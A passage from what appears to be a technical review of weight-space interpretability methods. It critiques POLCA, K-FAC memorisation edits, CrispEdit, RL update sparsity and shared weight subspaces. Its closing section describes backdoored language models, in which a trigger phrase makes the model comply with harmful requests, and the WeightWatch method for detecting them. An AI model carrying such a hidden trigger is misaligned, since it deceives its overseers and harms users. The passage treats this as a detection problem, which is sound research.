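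Computing λₙ exactly takes too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it by comparing how much the example's gradient and the average gradient changed along b. The estimate assumes that b is an eigenvector of every example's Hessian, which they concede is unlikely. The error probably did little harm, because they got nearly the same curves without the curvature term. (Their table gives a cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.99987 between the two versions, but those numbers have presumably changed places.)

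Adding up cₙ(b) over training gives a curve called the projected loss for each example and direction. For each direction separately, Kangaslahti and colleagues drop the examples whose projected loss rose and cluster the remaining curves by shape. A token can therefore belong to different clusters along different directions, so the method doesn't assume one skill per token.

The filter on examples removed 47 percent of tokens per direction in their arithmetic experiment and 53 percent in English text. They take this as a sign that any one direction is irrelevant to learning many examples. But a direction that raises an example's loss does affect that example, and random signs would also produce a share near half.

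### Three-digit addition

In the arithmetic experiment, a transformer with three layers and 9 million weights learned to add two three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked its loss on the four output digits of 1,250 sums. In 907 + 526 = 1433, for example, only the thousands and tens digits need a carry from the column to their right. They computed one basis direction every 200 training steps, for a total of 50.

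Clustering the ordinary loss curves sorted the tokens largely by digit position but did not isolate carrying. In the table, purity is the highest share of carry tokens in any cluster, and recall is the share of all carry tokens that this cluster contained, excluding outliers. Only clusters whose carries were mostly in the tens and hundreds count, because a carry into the thousands means only that the first digit is 1.

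| Curves clustered | Purity | Recall | Share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0 |
| Squared gradient along each direction | 0.664 | 0.947 | 0.284 |
| Loss Change Allocation, 50 largest weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.355 |
| POLCA, Hessians in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.304 |
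| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.031 |

If the digits are random, about 47 percent of the tens and hundreds digits need a carry, so 0.514 is barely better than not sorting the tokens. POLCA's 0.973 is a clear success on a skill the researchers could check.

The comparison gives POLCA some advantage. Its score comes from the best cluster in up to 50 separate clusterings, while the ordinary loss had only one clustering, and Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings to work well on this task. But the squared gradients and the single weights also had 50 clusterings and scored lower, so the number of clusterings can't fully explain POLCA's higher score.

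The last column is harder to interpret. For each curve f, Kangaslahti and colleagues find the step t that maximises

[f(t + 100) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − 100)]

and count a cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if this step comes, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened. They describe the step as the start of a breakthrough. But for a falling loss, the formula as printed is largest where the drop ends. For example 3 in the sigmoid table, it picks a point around step 360, when more than 90 percent of the drop is over. It also sets no minimum size, so even a curve that declines gradually has such a step. The figure of 0.355 shows that many projected curves level off late, which is weaker than showing that they fall suddenly.

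### Wikipedia text

*Loss in the Crowd* (2024), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, tested POLCA only on arithmetic. The later paper also uses 30 directions and 12,600 validation tokens to test it on a three-layer transformer with 40 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia.

English has no agreed list of skills to check the clusters against, so Kangaslahti and colleagues had to label them. A program tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. At each of the four positions, it took the smallest set of tags that covered 70 percent of the cluster, and kept only labels that needed at most two tags. The researchers then read each cluster's most common tokens and the ten examples nearest its centre, and wrote a more specific description. Four of the 30 directions failed the loss filter, and 22 of the other 26 had at least one cluster with a simple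 label.

Some clusters consisted of commas after parenthetical phrases, the word "of", or pieces of foreign names. The ordinary loss curves gave only two clusters, one for padding (filler that makes texts equally long) and one for continuing a noun that spans several tokens. POLCA separates more kinds of token, although many are easy to find by looking at the token itself. Five of the six directions the paper illustrates include a cluster of padding or repeated line breaks.

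The labels are also loose. The paper's text describes one cluster as predicting "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, while its table describes the same cluster as "from" and "the". One example is the "from" after "independence of Peru", where the word "independence" is a simpler reason to expect "from". Kangaslahti and colleagues also don't report how often a random group of tokens would get a simple label, which matters because nouns and punctuation are so common.

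### What a random direction can find

Along a given direction b, every example's loss curve contains the same factor, b·Δθ, which is the distance the weights moved along b. If the weights move along b in a burst, the curve of every example whose loss has a slope along b jumps up or down at that moment. Some of the common timing therefore comes from the optimiser and can occur even when the examples share no skill.

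This could also explain a pattern in the Wikipedia results. One cluster contained appositives, phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "A diaeresis, a type of diacritic". Another contained other phrases that follow a comma, such as list items. Their curves mirrored each other, which would happen if the two clusters had slopes of opposite sign along b. Plotting the weights' movement along b beside the clusters' curves would show how much of each jump comes from that movement.

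The examples differ only in their slopes and curvature along b. Two tokens whose gradients stay similar throughout training get similar curves along any direction, including a meaningless one. This is probably why random directions reached a purity of 0.902, compared with 0.792 for single weights. A pure cluster is evidence that the carry tokens have similar gradients, but it doesn't show that the direction represents carrying.

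The Hessian directions are better for detecting late changes, since random directions revealed hidden breakthroughs in only 3.1 percent of clusters. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tried other bases, including one from the Hessian at the end of training, and kept the one that worked best on arithmetic. They consider the ideal basis an open question. Each of their eigenvectors may mix several concepts, and directions that aren't perpendicular might separate those concepts better, as in the earlier example with a and b.

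### Timing and causation

Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that the directions can show where in the weights a breakthrough occurs, but they didn't remove or block any of the directions. The network has only 9 million weights, so removing one would take little compute. One could subtract the total movement along b from the trained weights, then compare accuracy on digits that need a carry with accuracy on those that don't. Subtracting equally long movements along other directions would be a control. Until someone does this, POLCA shows that certain tokens improved together while the weights moved along b, but not that the network uses b to carry digits.

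A direction may also be necessary for a skill without being specific to it. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) removed principal components of the training path from small networks that had learned three arithmetic tasks. Removing any one of the first three components broke all three tasks, so these components seem to hold computation that the tasks share.

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that networks learned intermediate steps of a computation while their loss was still almost flat. Ablations showed that individual steps were necessary for the task. POLCA divides up changes in the loss, so it would probably date such a skill to when the skill first improved the output, possibly long after the network began to learn it.

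### Larger models

Storing 50 directions for a model with 7 billion weights would take 350 billion numbers. POLCA also needs the slope of every example's loss along every direction at every checkpoint. In the addition experiment, with a checkpoint every 20 steps, that comes to 125 million slopes for only 5,000 tokens.

Kangaslahti and colleagues say the main obstacles are computing the Hessian and needing frequent checkpoints. Large training runs may not save their weights often enough. In the sigmoid example, a 500-step gap between checkpoints could contain five of the ten drops, making it impossible to separate those five by timing. The formula for cₙ(b) also becomes less accurate as the weights move further between checkpoints.

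They expect a basis that takes less compute to do almost as well, because shuffled and random directions gave clusters that were only slightly less pure. However, shuffling the checkpoints saves no compute because it still requires Hessian eigenvectors, and the random basis missed nearly all the late changes that POLCA is meant to find. The PCA of recent updates that Zhou and colleagues used to estimate sharp directions would be a more promising substitute.

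## Separating memorised from general computation by curvature

POLCA traces skills through training, so it needs checkpoints that few researchers have. Merullo and colleagues instead sorted the weight components of finished networks by curvature. They expected high-curvature components to be used on many different inputs, and low-curvature components on only a few, such as one memorised passage. Deleting the low-curvature components stopped most recitation, as the earlier comparison with SVD showed. It also made the language model much worse at arithmetic but left logical reasoning almost intact.

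### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier work had linked memorisation to high curvature. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) measured how sharply the loss curves around each training image, averaged over training epochs. The results agreed with independent scores of how much networks memorise each image. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. The usual explanation is that memorised answers are brittle, so a small change sharply raises the loss on that example. The directions with the lowest curvature therefore seem an odd place to look for memorised text.

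The difference comes from averaging over examples. Suppose a network has memorised 100 examples. Each uses its own private direction in weight space, and all 100 also use one shared direction. Each example's loss has a curvature of 100 along its private direction, 0 along the other 99 private directions, and 5 along the shared one. For any single example, the private direction is 20 times as sharp as the shared one. Averaged over all the examples, each private direction has a curvature of 100/100 = 1, while the shared direction still has 5.

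A step of length 0.1 along a private direction raises one example's loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, which raises the average by 0.005. The same step along the shared direction raises every example's loss by 0.025, so the average also rises by 0.025.

Averaging dilutes the private directions, by an amount that depends on the data. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel, but Fisher curvature is never negative, so it can't cancel. If 10 of the 100 examples were copies of the same passage, the average curvature along that passage's direction would be 10, twice that of the shared direction. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, but it can also make a memorised passage look like general computation. A passage that doesn't appear in the sample adds no curvature.

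The low average may have a second cause. Garg and colleagues measured curvature with respect to the input image, not the weights, and their average includes epochs before the network had fitted the example. Once a network recites a passage with near certainty, the passage may contribute little Fisher curvature even on its own, because the Fisher matrix gives confident predictions very little weight. Dilution and confidence would both put memorised text in low-curvature directions, so the success of the edit doesn't show which matters more.

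### How the edit works

Merullo and colleagues worked on the MLP blocks of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with publicly available training data. They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and collected the two K-FAC matrices for each layer, A for the inputs and G for the gradients at the outputs. They sampled the labels from the model's own predictions, so this step required no labelled examples. The edit then takes four steps:

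1. Find the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ.
2. Rewrite the weight matrix as W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
3. Rank the pairs (i, j) by their curvature λᵢμⱼ, and keep the highest until they hold a chosen share ρ of the total.
4. Set Cᵢⱼ to zero for all the other pairs.

For example, if the eigenvalues of G are 4 and 1 and those of A are 3 and 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Setting ρ = 0.6 keeps only the first pair, and setting ρ = 0.8 keeps the first two.

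The ranking ignores the size of Cᵢⱼ, which measures how strongly the layer uses the pair. Under the K-FAC approximation, deleting a pair changes the model's predictions by about ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². Deleting a pair with curvature 4 and a coefficient of 0.1 would change them by 0.02, and deleting one with curvature 1 and a coefficient of 3 would change them by 4.5, yet the edit deletes the second pair first. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a small reproduction project, proposes ranking by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² instead. That should do less damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text, but it might also protect memorised passages that the network has stored strongly. The project's description lists only the results expected from the original paper, so the project doesn't yet count as a replication.

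In the 7-billion-weight model, which has 32 layers, the best version of the edit changed two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, with ρ = 0.6. Merullo and colleagues found these settings by testing many combinations on known memorised passages, so the method is less unsupervised than it first appears. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from their employer, Goodfire, acknowledges this.

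### Which inputs activate which components

Before editing the model, Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly memorised and ordinary ("clean") text activated different parts of the spectrum. At the input to the MLP block in layer 22, the bottom half of the eigenvectors responded 23.1 percent more strongly to memorised text. The top tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to clean text, and the bands in between followed the same order. The singular vectors of the weights showed no such ordering, and in the last layer the top tenth of them responded 26 percent more strongly to memorised text.

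Part of this pattern could come from how the eigenvectors are defined. The comparison uses only the input side, and the leading eigenvectors of A are the directions in which activations on ordinary training text are largest. Unusual text would probably activate them less, whether or not the model had memorised it. Much of the memorised text is unusual. A random selection includes lists of numbers, HTML tutorials and website boilerplate. A better comparison would use equally unusual text that the model can't recite.

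An image classifier provides cleaner evidence. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet after giving 10 percent of the images random labels. The network could fit those labels only by memorising them, and the mislabelled photographs look like any others. In the last layer, the top tenth of eigenvectors responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to memorised ones. The separation generally grew with weight decay, so it depends on how the network was trained as well as on the data.

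### Recitation after the edit

The main comparison is with BalancedSubnet, the supervised method mentioned earlier. It learns which individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a given set of memorised passages and stays low on other text. The table gives the percentage of passages recited exactly and the percentage of quotations recited with at least three quarters of the tokens correct. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text, so lower is better.

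| Model | Edit | Web passages, exact | Quotations, exact | Quotations, near | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 19.0 |
| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 23.6 |
| 7B | K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 30.4 | 22.5 |
| 1B | None | 98.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 23.2 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0 | 57.0 | 66.0 | 25.4 |
| 1B | K-FAC | 2.8 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 26.5 |
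| 1B | SVD | 3.2 | 39.6 | 48.5 | 26.9 |

On the quotations, which weren't used to train any of the methods, K-FAC's advantage over SVD is much larger in the 1B model than in the 7B model. This suggests that the curvature basis does contribute something. Merullo and colleagues suggest that SVD may do so well because a layer's strongest singular vectors line up with the main directions of its inputs, which are also K-FAC's leading input directions. They didn't test this directly.

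The K-FAC edit raised the 7B model's perplexity by 20 percent. BalancedSubnet raised it slightly more, but kept the ranking of the ten most likely next tokens closer to the original (0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with 0.91 for K-FAC and SVD). In the 1B model, BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity of the three. On memorised text, it often produced nonsense, repeating the word "measure" over and over, while the K-FAC edit usually produced a fluent alternative.

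The edit also doesn't erase the memorised text completely. When Merullo and colleagues stress-tested it by perturbing the prompts' positions, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. SVD and BalancedSubnet showed similar increases. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

The edit reduced the share of mislabelled images for which the vision transformer gave the memorised label from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, and raised the share for which it gave the true label from 10.5 to 66.5 percent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent, compared with 67.8 percent after the SVD edit and 77.2 percent for a network trained without false labels. The network must therefore have contained much of the information needed to classify the mislabelled images correctly, even while it was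 giving the wrong answers.

### Arithmetic, facts and logic

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited language model on a range of benchmarks. On the ones they highlight, it reached 95 to 106 percent of its original score in logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on questions that came with a source text. It reached only 74 to 86 percent on factual questions without a source and 66 to 74 percent in maths. The table gives scores for some individual tests.

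| Test | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
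| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by a similar amount but did much less harm to arithmetic and to answering trivia from memory, so not every edit of this strength causes those losses. A fuller test would include the SVD edit and an edit that deletes random components of the same total size, both run on the same tasks. If these edits harmed arithmetic just as much, the losses would show that arithmetic is fragile, but not that it depends on low-curvature directions in particular.

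The gains in logic are less convincing. Scores on the Boolean test move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies that it has 250 questions, so the rise from 76.4 to 81.2 is a net gain of only 12 correct answers. Logical deduction improved with three objects, stayed the same with five and got worse with seven. These results support the claim that logical reasoning mostly survived the removal of memorised content, but they are little evidence that the removal improved it.

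The damage can be limited to a single step of a calculation. In one maths problem, the model had to add up the sheep in three cities, where the first has 20, the second has four times as many as the first, and the third has twice as many as the second. The edited model correctly worked out 20, 80 and 160, in the same words as the original model, but then gave their sum as 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations for why arithmetic lies in low-curvature directions. The model may have memorised many small sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other inputs use. The experiments can't distinguish the two. This seriously limits what we can learn about a network's computation from curvature, because a lookup table and an addition algorithm work very differently.

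The results for facts fit the idea that curvature reflects how often the model uses a direction. In a data set of factual relations, the edit hardly changed accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy fell by 78 percent on some of the rarest, such as a company's chief executive. The ranking of relations from common to rare is only approximate, since it comes from an earlier model with different training data.

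So the edit separates directions that many inputs use from directions that few use. A memorised poem and a rarely used skill can both end up on the low-curvature side, while a much-repeated slogan can end up on the high-curvature side with grammar rules. Merullo and colleagues accept that low-curvature directions might hold "precise and sophisticated structure", and they don't explain what any single pair uᵢvⱼᵀ computes. Judged by the earlier conditions for insight, the edit has an effect we can name, but it changes too much else to isolate memorisation.

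### Exact curvature and the choice of data

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) independently tested the separation on smaller networks. They computed each layer's exact Fisher matrix instead of the K-FAC approximation, and projected the layer's weights onto the matrix's top k eigenvectors. If the separation came only from K-FAC's assumption about inputs and errors, it should disappear with the exact matrix.

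In one experiment, researchers added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained an image classifier until it fitted every example. When they kept about 45 eigenvectors in the first layer, the network classified real photographs with nearly full accuracy but gave the memorised label to fewer than 30 percent of the noise images. The same procedure in the last layer did not separate the two kinds of image, since accuracy on both rose together as they kept more eigenvectors.

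In another experiment, the researchers mislabelled 10 percent of the photographs. The first layer again responded differently to the two groups. In a late convolutional layer, the groups separated clearly when the researchers computed the Fisher matrix only from correctly labelled examples, and less clearly when they included the mislabelled ones. When they ranked the directions of all the layers together, the separation broke down if the Fisher matrix included the mislabelled examples.

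This dependence on data fits the calculation with private and shared directions. If the sample contains no memorised examples, their private directions have no curvature. If memorised examples make up a tenth of the sample, the directions they use can rise in the ranking, especially if several of them share directions. A sample free of memorised text would be hard to assemble for a language model, because nobody has a complete list of what the model has memorised.

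Bernstein and colleagues tested a small transformer that predicts numbers. Each prompt contains examples of a hidden linear rule, which the model has to apply to a new input. The model was trained on a small set of rules. It first learned to work out new rules from the examples, but later lost much of this ability as it memorised the training set. When the researchers removed the low-curvature part of one MLP layer, predictions for new rules improved, closing about half the gap to the model's best earlier performance, while predictions for the memorised rules got worse. Doing the same to the attention layer in that block only made predictions worse.

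Here the edit recovered a general ability that memorisation had hidden. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish this "de-memorization" from unlearning, because it reduces memorisation overall and can't target a specific item.

### Writing into low-curvature directions

If moving the weights along low-curvature directions barely changes the model's loss on ordinary text, those directions should also be a good place to add new information. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) uses this to change facts in a language model without harming its other abilities. It fine-tunes the model on the new facts, but before each step it writes the gradient in terms of K-FAC's eigenvector pairs and deletes the high-curvature components. Merullo and colleagues instead delete low-curvature components, and they delete them from the weights rather than the update.

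Ikram and colleagues first checked the K-FAC approximation on a digit classifier small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They retrained it on pictures of clothing and measured how well it still recognised digits. The trade-off between the two tasks with K-FAC was reasonably close to the trade-off with the exact Hessian. A method that uses only the inputs' covariance did worse, so K-FAC's gradient covariance adds useful information.

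They then made 3,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The editing method AlphaEdit restricts changes according to a layer's inputs, and LocBF-FT fine-tunes a single layer chosen in advance. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | General knowledge | Following instructions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1 | 1.7 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
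| Fine-tuning | 46.8 | 43.1 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 60.6 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5 | 59.7 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

These scores come from prompts that frame each item as a question to answer. Without that framing, CrispEdit's success rate fell to 57.4 percent, and on another data set it was only 28.4 percent, compared with 73.9 percent for AlphaEdit. Ikram and colleagues' claim that CrispEdit "consistently tops editing performance" is therefore too strong, though CrispEdit preserved the model's general abilities much better than AlphaEdit did.

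CrispEdit preserved performance on school maths, whereas deleting low-curvature components from OLMo-2 cut it by a third. The models and layers differ, but the size of the change may explain much of the difference. For the pair with curvature 1 and a coefficient of 3, changing the coefficient by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, while deleting it raises the loss by ½ × 3² = 4.5. Small changes in low-curvature directions are safe on average, but the network may still depend on what is stored there.

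Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, derive a bound that supports the same point. Under the K-FAC approximation, a change ΔW to a layer adds at most ½κ‖ΔW‖² to the loss that measures how far the model's outputs have drifted. Here κ is the highest curvature in the permitted space, and ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared weight changes. They also found that Adam can push CrispEdit's updates back into high-curvature directions, because it rescales each coordinate of the projected gradient separately. CurvDelta avoids this by projecting the whole weight change, whatever the optimiser does.

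The paper uses the same space to add abilities and to remove knowledge. In maths and code, it reports competitive gains with less loss of general knowledge than other methods. On two unlearning benchmarks, the model forgot the targeted material while its other knowledge stayed close to that of a model retrained from scratch. Unlike the edit to OLMo-2, this unlearning requires examples of what to forget.

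Both methods protect only what the sample text depends on. Ikram and colleagues found that 100 samples were enough to preserve the benchmark scores, which makes sense if those benchmarks rely on directions that nearly all text uses. A sample that small can't contain most rare facts, and the results on company executives suggest that such facts lie in low-curvature directions, where new edits could overwrite them. Losing them would hardly change scores on general benchmarks. The version of CrispEdit for successive batches of edits protects its own earlier edits by adding the new facts' curvature to the running averages after each batch. It protects rare facts from the original training only if the sample includes them.

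## What the few directions changed by fine-tuning reveal

CrispEdit and CurvDelta restrict in advance which directions a fine-tuning change may use. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such restriction, but a few directions often seem to be enough. The change from fine-tuning should be easier to interpret than the full weights because it leaves out most of what the model had already learned.

### A few directions are enough, but almost any few will do

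In 2018, Li and colleagues measured how many directions training needs. They drew d random directions in weight space, made them the columns of a matrix P, and trained only the d numbers in a vector z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the starting point. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives close to full performance. Belrose and Scherlis noted that it is in the hundreds or low thousands for image classifiers. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained language model also needs few random directions.

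For example, suppose a network with three weights starts at (0,0,0) and its loss is (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3)². The loss is zero on the plane where the weights add up to 3. Training only along (1,0,0) reaches this plane at (3,0,0), and training only along (1,2,0) reaches it at (1,2,0). Nearly every line through the starting point crosses the plane, so the intrinsic dimension is one. But only (1,1,1), the direction unrestricted gradient descent takes, reflects the loss.

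A low intrinsic dimension therefore suggests that the task places few conditions on the weights. It doesn't show that any particular directions are meaningful. A small subspace is interesting only if it works better than random subspaces of the same size. The 20 dimensions that Xu, Yaras and colleagues computed from an untrained network met this test.

### What LoRA shows

LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on the same slack. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses

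W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 weights, about 0.4 percent as many as W. The product BA has rank at most 8, but Balzano and colleagues point out that W + BA generally doesn't have low rank.

LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change is often enough, but not that unrestricted fine-tuning makes a low-rank change. Similarly, reaching (3,0,0) in the three-weight network doesn't show that ordinary training changes only one weight.

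Some of an adapter's structure also comes from chance. Standard LoRA starts with B at zero and A at random values. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the chain rule gives a gradient of GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. The gradient for A is zero at first because B is zero, so with plain gradient descent the first step changes the layer by −ηGAᵀA. The output directions of this change come from the data, but its input directions are combinations of A's random rows. Later steps change A as well, but anyone interpreting an adapter's input singular vectors should first compare them with the initial A.

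### What reinforcement learning changes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten language models before and after RL. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

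The number of weights that fine-tuning changes seems to depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. Supervised training on a model's own successful answers left 91.2 percent of the weights unchanged. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, left 6.8 percent unchanged when the responses were unlike the model's own. Training on a model's own outputs tends to produce small gradients because the model already gives those outputs a high probability.

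The few changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report it, the average rank of the changes was more than 99 percent of the maximum. These changes could still be close to the kind that low-rank fine-tuning makes, because rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small. For example, if the true change to a matrix has the rows (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), it has rank one. If the computer can't store changes smaller than 0.5, the last entry becomes zero. The stored change is then sparse and has full rank, but a single rank-one term still accounts for 94 percent of the sum of its squared entries.

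A task also may not need every direction in a full-rank update. A 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab found that RL with rank-one LoRA can match ordinary RL. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discuss this result in *The Path Not Taken*.

### Weights that only seem unchanged

Zhu and colleagues argue that the sparsity comes mostly from rounding. Language models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding erases a change of 0.00002. Near 0.001, they are only about 0.000008 apart, so the same change alters the stored weight.

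Using a test that accounts for this spacing, they found that RL left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 19 percent for supervised fine-tuning. The sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which made more of the changes large enough to store. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which storing the weights with 32 bits largely removed the sparsity too, but did not improve performance.

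Mukherjee and colleagues retrained two models while freezing every weight that hadn't changed the first time, and the retrained models scored as well as the originals or slightly better. Updating the frozen weights was evidently unnecessary. Their gradients in the first run may still have been nonzero, since many of these weights could have received changes too small to store.

Both groups found that separate RL runs from the same starting model change many of the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied only the random seed, about 60 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. They suggest that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork. Rounding could account for some of the overlap, because small changes to the same large weights would be rounded away in every run. A better baseline would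 draw random sets of weights with the same mix of sizes as the weights that changed.

Rounding also complicates Zhu and colleagues' main claim that RL avoids a model's "principal" weights. To find these weights, they keep the largest singular terms of the original matrix and select the largest entries of the result. RL visibly changed fewer of these weights than chance would predict, and fewer still after they excluded the ones that are small in the original matrix. Rounding hides the most changes in large weights, so we should expect this pattern even if RL updated all weights alike.

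Another piece of evidence is that RL rotated the leading singular vectors of the original matrices much less than supervised fine-tuning did. But a small enough change can't rotate these vectors far, whichever way it points, by a theorem the paper also uses. A random change of the same size would be a useful control.

The other evidence comes from freezing weights. Zhu and colleagues trained only the top half of the principal weights in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and it learned more slowly than with any other choice they tried. Training the non-principal and small weights, about 70 percent of the total, closely matched ordinary RL. This supports the claim better because it tests what happens when RL can't change certain weights. It also fits the earlier finding that training can make progress outside the sharpest directions. However, the principal weights are only a stand-in for high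 curvature, which would have taken too much computation to measure.

Which weights fine-tuning changes depends on the coordinates used to represent the model. Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the network's function. After RL, the changed positions in those layers overlapped with the original run's only as much as expected by chance. A list of changed weights therefore doesn't describe what the network computes. Singular values don't change under such rotations, so they are safer for comparing models.

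### Directions that many models share

Fine-tuned models might also resemble one another. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) propose that networks with the same architecture converge on a small shared subspace in each layer, whatever their task or starting weights. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers and 50 versions of LLaMA-3 8B.

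The simplest version of the method puts the same layer's matrices from all the models side by side, subtracts the average column and runs an SVD. It then rebuilds each column as the average plus a combination of the leading singular vectors. For the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer vectors held most of the variation in each layer. Each rebuilt model still has its own coefficients for every column, so describing a whole model takes more than 16 numbers.

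Using 16 dimensions to rebuild five vision transformers that hadn't contributed to the shared subspace lowered their average accuracy from 91.3 to 87.8 percent. For nine image classifiers, each trained from scratch, average accuracy fell from 81.0 to 77.9 percent. Losses can be larger on individual tasks. In a set of five classifiers, accuracy at recognising pet breeds fell from 93.5 to 83.8 percent.

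Much of this similarity could exist because the 50 LLaMA models were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The simplest version of the method leaves the pretrained weights in the data it decomposes. A version that decomposes rows as well as columns moves them into the average, which the reconstruction then adds back. To find out what the fine-tuning changes have in common, researchers would have to subtract the pretrained weights from each model and test how well the shared directions reconstruct only the differences.

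The adapters come closest to this test because they contain only the change made by fine-tuning. Adapters for tasks outside the original set still worked well after reconstruction, while using the leftover directions instead worked much worse. But the leftover directions are by definition those with the least variation, so they are an easy baseline to beat. The main directions of the layer's inputs would be a harder baseline. A gradient is a sum of terms ghᵀ, where h is the layer's input, so if ordinary text always produces inputs in the same few directions, adapters for unrelated tasks will share those directions too.

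Kaushik and colleagues also prove a theorem about how accurately one can estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks. They say the theorem doesn't prove that such a subspace exists in real networks. If one does exist, the shared directions can't identify what any one model has learned, because models for different tasks all use them. That information would be in each model's coefficients along those directions.

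These findings seem to conflict mainly because they compare different things.

| Finding | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|
| Training needs few directions | Performance with and without a restriction on training |
| RL changes few weights, but at nearly full rank | One model's stored weights before and after RL |
| RL avoids the principal weights | The positions RL changed and the largest parts of the original matrix |
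| Models share a few directions | The weights or adapters of many models |

A single weight change could fit all four findings. It could have full rank because of many tiny singular values, have most of its size in a few directions that other models share, and still be replaceable by a rank-one adapter.

### Monitoring a model with its own weight changes

If the leading directions of a fine-tuning change correspond to new behaviour, they should help reveal behaviour the developer hasn't disclosed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) test this in *Watch the Weights*, mostly on models with known hidden behaviour. Some have a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

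The WeightWatch method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and runs an SVD on the difference. In the earlier SVD notation, fine-tuning has changed the layer's output for an input a by σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …, so an input that lines up with v₁ pushes the model's activations along u₁. WeightWatch takes the top 20 output vectors u from two matrices in every layer except the last three, which gives 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model.

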